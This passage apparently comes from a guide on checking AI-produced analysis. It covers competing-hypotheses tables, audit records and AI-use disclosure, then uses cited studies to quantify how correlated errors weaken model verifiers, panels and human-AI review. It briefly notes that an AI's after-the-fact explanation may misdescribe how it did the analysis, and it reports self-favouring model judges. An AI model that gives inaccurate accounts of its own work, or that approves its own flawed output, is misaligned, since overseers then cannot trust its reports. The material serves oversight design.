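|---|---|---|
| The overall return rate fell from 10% to 8% | Consistent | Consistent |
| None of the 60 most recent orders has come back | Consistent | Consistent |
| Without those orders, the return rate is still 10% | Inconsistent | Consistent |

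The first two rows fit the packaging explanation and the other explanation equally well, and only the third helps decide between them. An analyst who looked only for evidence supporting the packaging explanation could fill a page with facts like the first two and still not know which explanation was right.

The table is useful only if it includes the right explanation. If nobody thinks of the recent orders, the first column may have no inconsistencies. The technique also doesn't test whether the evidence is true. An AI that fills in the table can add an invented fact, so someone still has to check each row against its source.

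Controlled tests have given little support to analysis of competing hypotheses. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked intelligence analysts to judge probabilities. Those who had learned the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their final judgements were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested 50 analysts and found mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias. The trained analysts skipped some of its steps, so the disappointing results may partly reflect how people use the technique in practice.

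Devil's advocacy has a different weakness. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The participants were not intelligence analysts, but the result suggests that people may take an objection less seriously when they know someone was told to make it. An AI instructed to argue against a conclusion could have the same problem, although its objection may still point to a fact that people can check.

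### A signature or a record

A signature shows who is responsible for the work, but not what that person checked. The signature in *Mata* would have looked the same if the lawyer had read every case. ITCS, another theoretical computer science conference, similarly requires authors to take full responsibility for their papers. Such a rule can make people more careful because they have something to lose, but it leaves no record of the checking for a later reader to inspect.

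Financial auditors also have to keep a record. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, the record must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the reasons for significant conclusions. For the packaging analysis, the entry might read, "Counted all 300 orders in the new packaging, including 60 that customers can still return." A second reviewer could spot the problem from that entry without redoing the analysis, but not from a note that a manager had approved the figures.

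Disclosing the use of AI is different from recording the reasoning. STOC suggests that every paper include a paragraph on how the authors used AI, even if they used none. A reviewer might learn from such a paragraph that an AI wrote the proof of a certain lemma, which is a reason to read that proof closely, but the reviewer still needs the proof to judge whether the lemma is true.

A record of the checks can show readers what nobody checked. MIDAS recommends that researchers keep a "usage card" listing each AI tool, its task and how they verified the result. In the guide's example, Claude summarises 40 papers to help researchers decide which are relevant. The researchers read 12 in full and include them in their review. They also read three others that Claude considered relevant, but reject them. The card records no check of the other 25, so a reader can see that the review might be missing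 a relevant paper that Claude misjudged. In the shorter statement that MIDAS suggests for publication, the researchers report only that they read every included paper in full, without giving these numbers.

An explanation that an AI writes for the file after producing the analysis may not accurately describe how the analysis was done, so the file should also include a log of what the code did.

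## How much does a second check add?

A second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Two language models often fail on the same cases, so a second model usually catches fewer of the remaining errors than its accuracy suggests. A person's mistakes tend to overlap less with a model's, though this may change once the person sees the model's answer.

### Two verifiers and 1,000 conclusions

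Suppose an AI delivers 1,000 conclusions, 100 of them badly reasoned. A verifier checks them with a sensitivity of 0.726 and a specificity of 0.961, the figures that Yeadon and colleagues measured for Claude Fable 5 on physics solutions. It catches about 73 of the flawed conclusions, misses 27 and wrongly flags about 35 sound ones. In a real workplace, the error rate and the verifier's performance would both be different.

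Now a second verifier of the same quality checks all 1,000, and either verifier's flag counts. If their errors are independent, the second verifier misses 27.4% of the 27 flaws that got past the first, which leaves about 8. If their errors are identical, all 27 remain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If each verifier misses a share *m* of the flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

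*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The table applies the same formula to false alarms.

| Correlation between errors | Flaws missed by both | False alarms by either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 8 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 49 |
| 1 (identical) | 27 | 35 |

An independent second check catches about 20 more flawed conclusions but roughly doubles the false alarms. A team could instead act only when both verifiers flag a conclusion. If the verifiers' errors are independent, this would leave about one false alarm but let 47 flawed conclusions through.

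### How similar are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Comparing the two answers would therefore miss 60% of the cases where both models are wrong. Such matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. The 60% doesn't account for how often both models are wrong, so it is not a correlation of 0.6.

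This overlap distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged written answers by 39 models without a reference answer. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

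A verifier from another developer may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 models the same true and false claims and estimated each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose slightly with another way of reading the activations.

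According to the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in the example of 1,000 conclusions would reduce the missed flaws from about 15 to 13. Raising both verifiers' sensitivity to 0.8 would reduce them to 10, even at the original correlation. A more accurate second verifier can therefore be a better choice than one that differs more from the first.

### Models that check their own work

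*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and measured how much more often a solution was right if a verifier had accepted it. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Family may have mattered less in Gorbett and colleagues' study because the models there judged claims that neither had written.

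Models trained to reason at length gained especially little from checking their own work, perhaps because they already check it while solving the problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions.

Hiding who wrote an answer does not stop a model from favoring its own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh session and without being told who wrote them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

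Models sometimes have the knowledge to correct an error but do not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 models without special training in reasoning were 64.5% less likely to recover the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. But when Tsui presented models' real mistakes as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

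That low figure suggests that starting a new session will not catch many real errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends a new session on the grounds that a model seeing only the finished work has less reason to defend it. Its experiment, with 150 known errors in 30 pieces of work, favoured the new session, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds no significant difference. On a score combining errors found with false alarms avoided, the new session reached 28.6% and the old one 27.1%. In a related experiment, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62%.

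In Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Fable 5 was consistently worse at finding errors in solutions from its own model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own solutions along with others, and Claude Fable 5 checked some by Claude Opus 4.7. However, the samples were too small to rule out a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

### Panels of models

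Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth:

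*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

If the average correlation between judges stayed the same, even an unlimited number of them would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

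Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a panel fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. But when every model is wrong, no vote among their answers can be right, while a check that brings in new evidence can still find the error.

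### A person and a model

People's errors overlap with an AI's too, though usually less than another AI's do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 tasks, such as spotting false statements and unsafe plans. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the tasks the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

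The researchers could not capture much of that gain. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each, choosing between the person's answer and the model's did slightly worse on average than always relying on whichever of the two was better overall.

People who saw Sonnet's suggestions also made errors more like Sonnet's. On the tasks Sonnet got wrong, people without help were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw its three most likely answers were right 20.6% of the time. On the tasks Sonnet got right, people who saw the suggestions were more accurate by 7.3 percentage points. This comparison wasn't a controlled test of the suggestions' effect, but it agrees with the fact-checking experiments.

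How much the errors of people and models overlap depends on the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that people and models make correlated errors in forecasting, and that telling a model to be contrarian does not reliably prevent this. By contrast, in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and specially trained models judged 89 ideas for management research. The experts' majority was wrong on 52 ideas and the models on 33. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 expected if their errors were independent.

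People and models can also find the same kinds of error hard to detect. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same flawed reasoning they had shown to people, and missing steps were the hardest flaw to detect for both people and every model. When told to look for missing steps, the models found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

### What makes a second check different

A second check is more likely to find new errors if it uses different information or a different method. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how even the same model can usefully check its own work this way. The model can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, look up a source, recalculate a figure, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures.

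In the packaging analysis, a second model that reads the same table with the same instructions may well accept the 60 recent orders again. A reviewer who also has the company's 30-day returns policy has a reason to ask how old those orders are. Even a reviewer who didn't notice the problem could avoid it by using a different method. Counting returns within 30 days only for orders delivered at least 30 days ago would leave out the recent orders.

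*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) adds that a second model needs outside evidence, a standard fixed in advance, a record of failed attempts, and the authority to stop the work from being marked as complete.

The second reviewer should also reach a verdict before seeing the first one. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 783 of 1,000 mathematics problems correctly by itself, but only 743 after it reviewed another model's answers. On 254 problems, it had been right and the other model wrong, but it kept its correct answer on only 157 of them. When it reviewed its own answers instead, it kept 253, so the losses came from seeing the other model's answer, not from answering twice. A blind check takes more work because the reviewer has to redo part of the analysis.

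### Agreement is still evidence

A conclusion is less likely to be flawed if a second imperfect verifier also passes it, unless the two verifiers make identical mistakes. In the example, 10% of the conclusions are flawed before checking. Of those that one verifier passes, 3.1% are flawed. Of those that both pass, 1.8% are flawed if the verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, and 0.9% if their errors are independent.

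Kohli's judges were individually right only about two thirds of the time, but how far they agreed was a good guide to which answers were doubtful. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right in 90.9% of cases, compared with 63.1% when they were split. Unanimity was not proof, though, because the judges were unanimous and wrong far more often than independent judges would have been.

Agreement among one model's own runs is weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, which date from 2025, with 50 runs per question. Answers with more agreement were right more often in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of the largest model's runs agreed on a graduate-level science question, their answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding recommends using agreement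 to decide where to put more effort, but not as a measure of confidence by itself.

### Where to spend review time

A check is worth doing if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

chance of a flaw × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a check finds half of all flaws and takes an hour of a reviewer's time, worth $60. A report that could trigger a $50,000 product recall has a 3% chance of being flawed, so checking it saves $750 on average. A figure in an internal newsletter has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the mistake would cost only $100, so checking it saves $15 on average. Only the report is worth an hour of checking, although the figure is ten times as likely to be wrong. A check that takes seconds, such as rerunning code, can be worth doing on both.

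When the stakes are similar, flagged conclusions should get a second check first. In the example, 73 of the first verifier's 108 flags are real, while 100 randomly chosen conclusions that it passed would contain about three flaws. Cases on which verifiers disagree should come next. Among Kohli's sentence pairs, 100 split decisions would contain about 37 errors, compared with about 9 in 100 unanimous ones. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) finds that a different kind of evidence helps most when a single vote can change the panel's decision, as in a 5–4 split.

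Errors that every verifier accepts are harder to find. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes testing how often a panel wrongly agrees on altered factual claims, and checks the panel's riskiest acceptances against sources. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models both accepted. Given one such claim and one true claim, it rated the false one more suspicious about 82% of the time on familiar material, but only 64% to 66% on new datasets.

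They also describe a simpler test that needs no known answers. A reviewer asks each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. Depending on the dataset, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot expose a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

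Reviewers should therefore keep some time for conclusions that every verifier passed, starting with those where an error would do the most harm. They should also check some at random, or they will not learn how often their verifiers all pass a flawed conclusion. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 3 of 100 sampled conclusions are flawed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.
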